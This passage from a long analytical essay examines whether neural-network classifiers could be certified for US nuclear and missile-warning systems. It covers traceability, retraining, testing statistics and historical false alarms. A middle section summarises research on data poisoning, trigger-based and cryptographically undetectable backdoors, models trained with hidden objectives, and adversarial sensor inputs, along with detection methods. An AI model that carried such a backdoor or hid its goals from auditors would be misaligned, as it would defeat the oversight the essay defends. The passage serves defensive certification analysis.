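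It is unclear whether the new edition has been published or covers learned components. The Department of the Air Force's more recent instruction on nuclear certification still lists the manual's 2012 edition among its references, so it does not show what the new one contains. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that the necessary safety and security frameworks were not yet in place, and the public record on this manual is consistent with that.

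The Air Force has been more direct about aircraft. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns program offices that neural networks and similar software typically fail some of the verification criteria for safety-critical software, because they can behave unpredictably and the usual tests and analysis may not be enough. The advisory doesn't ban such software. It recommends that offices consult specialists early, and says some will probably need special architectures and a tailored set of standards. The advisory covers airworthiness rather than nuclear surety, but nuclear certification faces the same problem.

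The Pentagon also has new rules, in effect since 8 September 2026, for software that AI helps to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Verifiers can apply Manual 91-119 to this software because the AI produces ordinary code that they can read. The manual is harder to apply to a learned component, whose weights nobody wrote.

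### A neural network in the same process

Under the manual, data files and configuration files are software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so a supplier shouldn't be able to avoid the whole procedure by classifying the weights as data.

A trained network consists of a file of weights and a program that uses them to turn sensor readings into a score. The program is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds. A developer could write it in C, allocate all its memory at startup, and make it run the same steps in the same order every time. It would then meet most of the coding rules.

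The weights can also meet several requirements. If the developer freezes them after training, the network can't change its own behaviour in service. A network that kept learning in service would in substance break the rule against self-modification, even if its program stayed the same. The developer can keep every version under configuration control and sign it cryptographically, and the system can check the signature whenever it starts. The verifiers can use their own tools throughout.

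The rules on predictable execution would be much harder to meet with a large language model than with a small classifier. Large networks usually run on graphics processors that divide the work among many cores, and differences in the order of additions can change the result slightly. A small classifier on a simple processor avoids this. The manual also doesn't allow general-purpose computers in components that can affect a critical signal.

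The trouble starts with traceability. Suppose one requirement is that the classifier must not report a missile when it sees sunlight reflected off a cloud. In written code, a verifier would look for the lines that test for reflections. In a simple network, each layer calculates

*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of readings, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of further adjustable numbers. The layer multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and passes *h* to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Readings from clouds, satellites and missiles all go through the same tables. An honest trace would link every requirement to the entire file of weights, and if the classifier failed on clouds, the trace wouldn't help anybody find the fault.

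The developer could instead trace the requirement to training examples and tests. It might show that the training data included 2,000 recordings of reflections and that the classifier correctly handled another 500. This evidence is useful, but it shows what the developer tried to teach and how the network performed on particular examples, not the rule the network learned. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal parts compute, can sometimes link a group of values to a recognisable feature. A certifier would need nearly all of the network explained in this way, because the fault could be in any part left unexplained.

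The supplier's best argument is that training resembles compilation. Verifiers read source code rather than the machine code a compiler makes from it, so perhaps they should treat the training data and training program as the source and the weights as the compiled product. The manual gives this some support, because it generally covers the product of any technology that automatically translates a design language into an operational format.

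But a programming language gives each statement a defined meaning, which a correct compiler preserves. Training comes with no such guarantee, and the finished network may even get some of its training examples wrong. Someone who had read every training example would therefore still not know what the network does, even though reading every line of a conventional program would give them the whole specification of its behaviour.

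Statement coverage also loses its value. In conventional software, a hidden instruction to ignore a certain missile might appear as a branch that no test reached. A simple neural network runs the same lines of code for every input, so a single test can reach full coverage. That would satisfy the wording of the rule but provide almost no evidence of how the network responds to other inputs.

This undermines the central purpose of cross-check analysis, which is to show that the software performs its authorized functions "and nothing else". Testing every possible input would show this, and the manual accepts such a test for one small piece of software that manages memory addresses. But a classifier that reads only 100 one-byte values has 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴¹, which is too many to test. Formal proof can sometimes cover a range of inputs without testing each one, though it requires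 a precise statement of what the network must do.

If software fails a requirement, the program office can ask for a deviation. That might be reasonable for a rule about programming languages, but a deviation from the rule against unintended functions would give up the main thing that cross-check analysis is supposed to establish.

### What happens after retraining

Regression testing saves effort when a change is small. The verifiers or developers use the trace to find which sections changed, then focus on tests of those sections and their connections to nuclear code. If the developer has to rebuild the nuclear code without changing it, the developer should provide evidence that the certified part is still identical, possibly by comparing the steps of the build.

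Retraining defeats this method. Training adjusts the weights by repeating a step such as

*w* → *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

Here *L* measures the error on some examples, the gradient ∇*L* shows how that error changes with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. Each step usually changes a large share of the weights. If analysts add 500 recordings of a new missile and retrain the whole classifier, the verifiers may have no unchanged section that they can skip. The network may also get worse at recognising older missiles, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Repeating the old tests would catch some of this, but not errors on readings that the tests never included.

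If the classifier counted as nuclear critical software, each new set of weights would therefore need a new cross-check analysis. Under the manual, some test equipment does not need a new evaluation if only the constants that set a test's limits have changed. Weights are not comparable to those constants, though a supplier might claim they are, because changing them alters what the classifier does.

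The developer could reduce the work by leaving the old network unchanged and training a small, separate detector for the new missile. A few lines of hand-written code could then report an attack if either the network or the detector reported one. The old test results would still apply to the old network, and the combined false-alarm rate could be no higher than the sum of the two separate rates. Verifiers could concentrate on the new detector and the code that joins it to the network. After many such additions, though, the sum of the false-alarm rates might become unacceptable. The safety branch can require a full check when small changes accumulate.

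Freezing most of the network and retraining only its last layer helps less. The verifiers could confirm that the earlier layers were unchanged, but every reading still passes through the retrained layer, so any output could change.

The manual bars continuous delivery, the common commercial practice of releasing frequent updates after automated tests, for any software that needs one of the two independent checks. Continuous delivery treats the developer's own testing as sufficient, which the Air Force considers contrary to Pentagon surety policy. Other software in the weapon system may be updated continuously only if the nuclear critical software accepts no input from it. A component whose purpose is to send its conclusions to nuclear critical software could not meet that condition.

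### Sabotage through data, weights and sensors

In cross-check analysis, the verifiers also assume that somebody may have tampered with the software. They look for malicious functions, protect their own work against interference, and report any signs of sabotage directly to the safety branch. The developer must obtain compilers in a way that keeps malicious code out, for example through a "blind buy", in which the seller doesn't know that the tool is for a nuclear weapon system. The developer may use open-source or commercial software only after a full review of the source code.

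An attacker can corrupt a learned component through its training examples alone, whereas corrupting conventional code requires putting malicious instructions in the program or the tools that build it. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples so that ordinary training produces the fault the attacker wants. One possible fault is a *backdoor*, which lets the network behave normally until the input contains a hidden trigger. A poisoned classifier might detect every missile in the test set but miss one whose infrared signal flickered in a particular way.

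Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a trigger. If it consisted of four specific one-byte values in fixed positions, a random input would match it about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of finding it. A search that used the weights might do much better, but the verifiers wouldn't know what kind of trigger to look for.

An attacker may not need many examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added to the training data documents in which a short trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, then tested whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish. The attack was unreliable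 with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size they tried. For the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

The experiment undermines the assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets safer, at least for simple backdoors in language models. It did not test a sensor classifier, and making a model produce gibberish is much easier than making a classifier ignore one missile without harming its performance on others. But certifiers now need evidence before they treat a tiny share of bad data as harmless.

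Other backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical proof. One of its constructions uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. A dishonest supplier alters a classifier so that it changes its answer whenever the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. A tester who can see only inputs and outputs would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

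A verifier who examined the altered model might notice the part that checks signatures. The researchers therefore designed another backdoor, for a simpler family of learned models, that survives a full inspection. The supplier trains the model on unaltered data with the normal algorithm, but tampers with the algorithm's random numbers. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell the corrupted model from a clean one, as long as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard really is hard.

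The proof means that no practical test of a finished model can guarantee to find every backdoor, so a cross-check analysis that began when the supplier handed over the weights would start too late. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and the proof that backdoors can stay hidden even when the model is inspected covers only certain kinds of model.

Recent work on detection is more encouraging when investigators can see inside the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The study tested a hidden aim rather than a backdoor with a trigger, but it supports the manual's requirement that verifiers be given more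 than the finished product.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers directly. Language models with backdoors tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples. The scanner extracts fragments of these examples from a model, looks for internal patterns typical of a backdoor, and reconstructs likely triggers without knowing them beforehand. It needs access to the weights, and works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. Neither study shows that these methods would work on radar and infrared data, or how well they would work against a foreign intelligence service that knew about them and designed its backdoor to avoid them.

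An attacker can also manipulate what the sensors see without touching the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why small changes can be enough in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes its score as the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all its readings. If an attacker shifts each reading by a small amount *ε* in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by *ε* times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 1,000 readings, an average weight of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 in each reading, the score falls by 1. That drop could move a real missile's score below the warning threshold even though no single reading looks unusual.

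Doing this with a real missile would be much harder than editing a computer file. The attacker would have to shape exhaust, decoys or jamming so that the right changes survived distance, weather and sensor noise, and would probably need the model's weights or a good imitation of the model. Having to fool two different sensors would make the attack harder still. But it would not require entering an American network or bribing an employee.

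Most of these attacks become easier if the attacker can reach a supplier. A classifier's supply chain may include the people who label its data, simulators that generate artificial examples, software libraries, and perhaps a pretrained network that the developer downloaded as a starting point. The original maker often keeps such a network's training data private, so verifiers would have nothing equivalent to source code to review. Yet MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's new software instruction tells the department to consider existing, open-source and commercial software before developing anything new. That preference may suit office software, but a program manager who applied it to a warning classifier would find it much harder to show that nobody had tampered with the classifier.

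### Controlled data, in-house training and isolation

If the government controlled the training data, poisoning would be much less of a worry. The 250-document experiment matters most for models that learn from the open internet, where anyone can publish a page. A warning classifier could learn from classified recordings that few people can alter. The government could log every change, have two people approve each label and keep an untouched copy for the verifiers. An insider could still poison the data, but would be more likely to get caught.

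Missile warning has an unusual weakness, though, because some of the training data comes from an adversary's own launches. Russia could give its test missiles a signature that it didn't intend to use in war. American analysts might then label every recording correctly and still train the classifier on misleading examples. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this. Access controls wouldn't stop it, so analysts would need other intelligence about how the missiles might behave in war.

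In-house training would remove some suppliers and let the government watch the whole process. American weapons laboratories are already building the means for this kind of work. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, describes a network of AI supercomputers that will use classified government data. The nuclear uses described are designing warheads, finding materials and speeding up production. This shows that the government can assemble the computing power and data, but not that anyone is training a warning system.

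Control of training would also allow a version of the manual's bit-for-bit comparison. The verifiers could repeat the training with the same data, program and starting random numbers, and check that they got exactly the same weights. They would need hardware and software that give identical results every time, which can slow training down. A match would show that nobody had swapped the weights afterwards, but not that the data was clean, since repeating the training on poisoned data would reproduce the same backdoor. The verifiers should also generate the random numbers themselves, so that a dishonest developer couldn't hide a backdoor in them, as Goldwasser and her colleagues did.

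Moving the work to a government laboratory could change who certifies it. The Air Force manual exempts software that the Department of Energy produced and qualified for its own equipment, provided the software runs in the environments it was qualified for. A learned component inside a warhead might therefore never go through the Air Force procedure. The Department of Energy's current surety order sets an objective of addressing vulnerabilities throughout a weapon's life, but doesn't specify how a laboratory should inspect a set of weights. The exemption would not apply to a classifier in an Air Force or Space Force warning centre.

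Isolation, the last of the three defences, means keeping the classifier off outside networks and accepting new weights only through a controlled process. It would make the weights harder to steal or replace, and without them an attacker would have more difficulty designing a deceptive input. It could also stop a corrupted classifier from sending information out. But the classifier needs sensor data to work, and an adversary can put a trigger in front of a sensor by launching a missile.

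## Setting a failure rate and testing against it

A classifier that nobody has tampered with will still make mistakes. Before an office can approve it, somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and find evidence that the classifier makes fewer. American officials set such limits for warheads in 1968, and those are an obvious starting point for setting limits for AI. But engineers have methods for showing that a warhead meets its limits which don't work for a neural network.

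### The limits for warheads

The Department of Energy sets three safety limits for nuclear weapons. Until a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per event in an accident or other abnormal environment. The third limit, for *one-point safety*, applies if the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash or a fire. The chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT must then not exceed one in a million.

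The Department of Energy uses these figures as its position when it negotiates the requirements for new and refurbished weapons with the Pentagon. Its 2009 order had the same figures, but at that time the department allowed a design to miss them if the secretaries of energy and defense agreed in writing that there were overriding reasons.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 1996 safety manual, *DoD 3150.2-M*, sets the same limits and adds two looser ones for weapons already in use. After launch but before the final arming signal, faults in a warhead may cause a premature detonation in no more than one in 10,000 cases. After a bomb receives its prearm signal, the limit for a detonation that would endanger the aircraft is one in 1,000.

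The main limits come from a letter by Carl Walske, who led the committee that passed military requirements to the weapon designers. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an earlier Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime, and Walske specified both when he set the limits.

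These warhead limits all concern a weapon that detonates too early, not a warning or decision system. The Pentagon's four standards for whole weapon systems contain no numbers. A limit on false warnings may exist in a classified requirement or elsewhere in the public record.

Anyone setting such a limit would also have to choose its units. A classifier that scores ten readings a second handles about 315 million a year, so one false alarm per million readings would mean about 315 false alarms a year. If the limit were instead one per million *alerts* (events unusual enough for an officer to look into), ten alerts a day would allow one false alarm about every 270 years.

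### Why the numbers work for hardware

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that engineers could hardly ever verify a one-in-a-million failure rate by testing, because they would need far more parts than the factories will ever make. The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation, but they are too few and too different from one another to support a statistical estimate of the next one.

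Engineers break the problem into parts instead. They protect the components that can fire the weapon with several safety subsystems, made up of barriers, stronglinks and weaklinks. Suppose each subsystem fails in one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two subsystems fail together in one accident in a million (0.001 × 0.001), and three in one in a billion. Testing a switch a few thousand times is practical, so engineers can check the one-in-a-thousand rate by testing and use it to calculate the combined rate.

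The smaller claims are believable because they rest on physics. A weaklink may contain a material that melts at a known temperature in any kind of fire, including one that no designer imagined. A stronglink locks permanently if it receives the wrong pattern of pulses, whatever produced them. The engineers therefore need to understand only the few ways in which heat, force or electricity could reach the explosive, rather than predict every accident. They can check that understanding by burning, crushing and electrifying real parts.

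Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can badly underestimate the danger if one event can defeat several of them. In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, and according to Weaver, the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear detonation.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of these safety devices, later found that some of their basic assumptions about materials were wrong. In fires, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. More than two decades after Walske's letter, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the improved safety design. *Nuclear weapon safety* summarises the findings of an expert panel, which warned that some weapons still lacked the data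 for a credible safety analysis. The figure of one in a billion therefore depends on an engineering argument that has needed correction.

A neural network doesn't divide up in this way. An error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input, so a verifier can't give each layer its own failure rate and multiply the rates. The weights also have no property like a melting point that would make the network fail safely in conditions the designers didn't expect. The obvious alternative is to test the whole network and count its mistakes.

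### How many trials it takes

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough trials that a component with exactly that rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing:

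(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, testers need roughly 3/*p* trials without a failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 3 million trials, or about 820 years at ten alerts a day. For one in a billion, it is about 820,000 years. If the component fails once during the test, testers need about 4.7/*p* trials in total.

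By the same formula, showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per century takes about three centuries of live operation without one. Handling more alerts doesn't shorten the wait, because the system must then make a mistake on a smaller share of them to stay within the same limit.

More modest claims can be tested. If the Space Force ran a new classifier alongside its existing software for a year, without anyone acting on its results, it would collect about 3,650 alerts. If the classifier raised no false alarms, the test would support a claim that its false-alarm rate is below about one in 1,200. A claim of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 alerts, or about eight years. An archive of old recordings could supply them at once if the developer hadn't used those recordings in training. Strictly speaking, though, each retraining would require a new count.

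### The limits of testing software

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered programs such as flight controls, for which regulators want a failure probability of around one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

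They then looked at the main ways around the problem. One was to study how fast a program improves as programmers fix its faults, and to extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after fixing 23 faults. But the last of these would cause a failure so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

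Another idea was to copy the warhead designers. Separate teams would write several versions of a program, and the computer would take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

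Testers can miss this kind of dependence even in a long test. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

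Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose the assessor begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance of getting through another *m* without one is

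(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this is about a half. So after 3 million alerts with no failure, the assessor should give only about even odds that the next 3 million will also be free of failures. An assessor can finish with much greater confidence only by starting with it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any evidence available before testing could justify that initial confidence at such extreme levels. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

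Industry has accepted part of this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing most strongly for its highest safety level. The standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Prior evidence and simulation

Later researchers, Littlewood among them, tried to make careful use of what an assessor knows before testing. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a program never fails. The method then assumes that, if the program does fail, its failure rate is just above the limit *p*, where tests are least likely to expose it. After *n* trials without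 a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

For a limit of one in a million, this reaches 95% after about 750,000 trials, a quarter of the original number. Those trials would still take about 205 years at ten alerts a day. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 2.9 million trials, almost the original number, while one who starts out 95% sure needs none.

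The result therefore depends heavily on where the first figure comes from. For a short program that reviewers can read line by line, 90% might be reasonable. Almost every classifier makes some errors, so nobody could defend a 90% belief that one never fails. An assessor could use a weaker belief, such as that the classifier fails less than once in 10 million alerts, and the calculation would give much the same result. But no one has an established way to justify that belief about learned weights either.

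Simulation looks more promising for warning systems. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their target would take more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months for one that receives one input a day. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers have to work out the right answer for every test.

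A classifier that judges ten alerts a day comes close to this exception. At a tenth of a second each, 3 million simulated alerts would take three and a half days on one computer, and 3 billion would take about five weeks on 100 computers. The correct answer for each alert is also known, because the simulator generated it as either a missile or a cloud. The 820 years needed to collect 3 million real alerts are therefore no longer the obstacle, and the validity of the test depends on whether the simulated alerts resemble real ones.

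Weapon designers rely on simulation too, but they correct it with physical tests. They can heat a real stronglink and compare the result with the model. Testers can check a simulated rocket plume against a recorded launch, but they have nothing to check a simulated nuclear war against.

### What a single alarm is worth

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce alarms that are nearly always wrong, because real attacks are so rare. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one alert in a million is a real attack, that a sensor and its software detect 99% of real attacks, and that they raise a false alarm on one harmless alert in 10,000. In a million alerts, they will report 0.99 real attacks on average and about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

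0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, and people who ignore how rare attacks are commit base-rate neglect. An officer who knew only that the system was "99.99% accurate" on harmless alerts might be nearly certain that an attack was under way, although the odds against it were about a hundred to one.

Adding a second sensor with the same error rates makes attack warnings much more reliable if the two sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors detect the attack in 98% of real attacks, and both raise a false alarm in only one of every 100 million harmless alerts. When both report an attack, they are right about 99% of the time. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause that affects both at once, shared causes alone produce ten joint false alarms per million harmless alerts. An attack report from both sensors is then right only about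 9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Real attacks reported per million alerts | False reports per million alerts | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |

For a joint report to be right 90% of the time, the two sensors could share no more than about one false alarm in a thousand. That means one joint false alarm per 10 million alerts. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million alerts, or more than 8,000 years at ten a day. Testing each sensor separately doesn't solve this, since separate results don't show how often both fail together.

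The answer also depends on the prior. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the prior probability of an attack at one in a thousand. An alert from the same single sensor would then be right about 91% of the time. But nobody can measure how likely an attack is on a given evening, so the figure would depend mostly on the officer's fear of war. If that fear were mistaken, the calculation would make a false alarm look like strong evidence of an attack. Political tension therefore increases the damage a false alarm can do, even if the equipment works as well as before.

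### One model reading two sensors

The Pentagon looks for two reports based on different physical principles, which helps keep the portion of failures they share small. A single neural network that reads both sensor streams could undo much of this benefit, even if the sensors remained independent.

This can happen through training. The developer rewards the network for the right final answer and doesn't require it to judge each sensor separately. In nearly all the training examples, a bright infrared plume and a missile-like radar track appear together, so the network may learn to give the radar data little weight when the plume is bright enough. It might then treat faint radar clutter as confirmation, or give a high score on infrared data alone. The officer would see one confident score and might assume that both sensors supported it.

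The two streams would also share a clock, training data and network weights. An error in the clock that matches radar readings to infrared readings could make two unrelated objects look like one missile. If analysts had mislabelled some training examples, or the simulator had made missiles look too neat, the same mistake could affect how the network interprets both kinds of data. Corrupted weights would also affect both.

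Designers could have separate teams train one network on radar and another on infrared, using different data, and let a few lines of ordinary code compare the results. Officers could then see when the two disagreed. This arrangement gives up some accuracy, because a combined network can recognise an attack that leaves only a faint trace in each stream. It also doesn't guarantee that the networks will fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes, and two networks that learned from similar simulated attacks might do so too. I know of no public measurement of how often separately trained warning classifiers fail together, so multiplying their error rates to estimate the joint failure rate would be a guess.

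### Four false alarms

Warning systems have falsely reported attacks several times. The four best-known cases all predate machine learning, and in each the equipment gave no indication that the warning was uncertain.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the Moon rising over Norway, and its computer interpreted the echoes as a large Soviet missile attack. The display at the North American air defence headquarters showed a certainty of 99.9%. The radar's beam was strong enough to bring back an echo from almost 400,000 kilometres away, and the designers hadn't programmed the computer to reject one. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. No other evidence of an attack appeared.

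On 9 November 1979, displays at the same headquarters, by then inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and at other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, though the President was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites, found that none had detected anything, and called off the alert after a few minutes. Simulated attack data used for tests and training had entered the live warning system.

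On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed a few missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, command posts had different figures, and the sensors showed no missiles. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had been replacing zeros with twos in messages giving the number of missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

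The Soviet case happened on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's infrared sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors, though he later said he hadn't been certain. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet ground radars later found nothing, but Petrov had to decide before they could have detected the missiles.

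### What the cases can prove about AI

The incidents involving the Moon and the sunlit clouds most closely resemble the problem a learned classifier would face. In both cases the sensor worked, but something outside the designers' experience looked like an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that older systems built from fixed rules often do badly in unfamiliar situations because they can only follow those rules. A network trained on years of infrared recordings might well have learned to ignore sunlit clouds. But it would be no better prepared than the rule-based program for a phenomenon missing from the recordings, and it could still give that phenomenon a high score.

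Better classification wouldn't have helped in the other two cases. In 1979, the false data described a realistic attack, so even an excellent classifier would have reported one. In 1980, the sensors and their software correctly found nothing, and the fault was in the equipment that passed messages between command posts. Software that looked for inconsistent numbers might have caught that fault quickly, but so would a simple check on message format.

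The two American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a reason to keep giving officers access to each sensor's data before any software combines it. In both cases, officers found the error by checking that data. If a network combined everything early and stored only its score, they would have less to check.

The cases can't show how often AI would raise false alarms, or whether it would do better or worse than the older systems. Governments have disclosed only some of their alarms, and the famous ones are not a random sample. The cases are also weak evidence that people will catch the next error. If each of the four was an independent test of whether a serious false alarm leads to nuclear war, four tests without a war are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of war as high as 53% per alarm, because (1 − 0.53)⁴ is about 0.05. The real chance was probably much lower, but the evidence for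 that is what the officers knew and did, and the absence of any order to launch, rather than the number of alarms that ended without war.

Petrov's reasoning is also hard to turn into a requirement. He treated a small attack as unlikely, which was sensible given what he knew about American plans. But an enemy who knew that Soviet officers thought this way could have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. Training a classifier to dismiss small attacks would reduce false alarms like Petrov's but increase the risk of missing a real small attack.

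### Training for an attack that has never happened

No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another. The only two nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, used bombs dropped from aircraft, and Japan had no nuclear weapons or missile-warning network. So nobody has a recording of what today's radars and satellites would detect in a nuclear attack, let alone the thousands of varied recordings a developer would want.

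Real data can fill part of the gap. States test their missiles, launch rockets into space and fire conventional missiles in war, and the sensors record many of these flights. Some of the recordings show what a single missile of a known type looks like, usually in good conditions, but they don't show a massed attack amid decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, so most direct measurements of how such explosions disturb radar were made more than sixty years ago, with the instruments of the time.

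Developers have to create the rest as *synthetic data*, which a simulator generates from physical models and assumptions about the enemy. They can produce any number of attacks, vary the weather and the number of missiles, and include types of missile not yet seen in flight. But the classifier learns about war as the simulator's designers imagine it, and it may also learn accidental features of the simulator. If the noise in every simulated missile recording is slightly smoother than in real ones, the network might use that smoothness to identify missiles. It would then do very well on more data from the same simulator but badly on a real missile.

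Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for operation under conditions unlike those in the training data. The test-burden formula assumes that trials resemble real use, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose that a fraction *d* of real cases are of a kind that the tests never included, and that the component's failure rate on all other cases is at most *p*. Since nobody has evidence about the missing cases, the overall failure rate could be as high as

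*d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*

Suppose 3 million simulated attacks without a miss put *p* at one in a million, but 1% of real attacks would be unlike anything in the simulator. The classifier could then miss about 1% of real attacks, 10,000 times the measured limit. More runs of the same simulator would reduce *p* but not *d*. To support a claim of one in a million, the designers would need to be sure that their simulator left out fewer than one real attack in a million, which they cannot check.

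An enemy would also try to choose a time, route, decoys and jamming that the warning system handled badly, so a nuclear attack would not be a random draw from the possible attacks. There might be only one attack, and an enemy who found an arrangement of missiles that fooled the classifier would use it, even if that arrangement made up a tiny share of the simulated cases. The average failure rate over simulated attacks would then be a very poor guide to how the system would perform in the real one.

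Testers can still learn something about *d*. They can train a classifier only on simulated data and check whether it recognises real launches. A second team can also build its own simulator without seeing the first. If the classifier scores 99.9% on one and 90% on the other, its score depends on the modellers' assumptions. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it does not, because both teams would probably draw on the same intelligence about foreign missiles.

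Developers can therefore test a warning classifier's false-alarm rate on real data, but they can test its detection rate only in simulation. Tens of thousands of recorded peacetime alerts could support a claim that it raises a false alarm on fewer than one in 10,000, as long as the sensors and surroundings don't change much. Even a claim that it detects 99% of attacks would need about 300 attacks without a miss, and there are no real attacks to test it on. A developer could honestly report that the classifier detected 99% of attacks in a named simulator, and list the missile types, jamming and sensor damage simulated.

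## Mathematical proof, runtime monitors and fixed limits

Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, however long it runs. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a region. This already works well for some small networks. Where it doesn't, engineers can limit the harm from a wrong output by surrounding the network with simple software that they can prove correct.

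### A proof worked by hand

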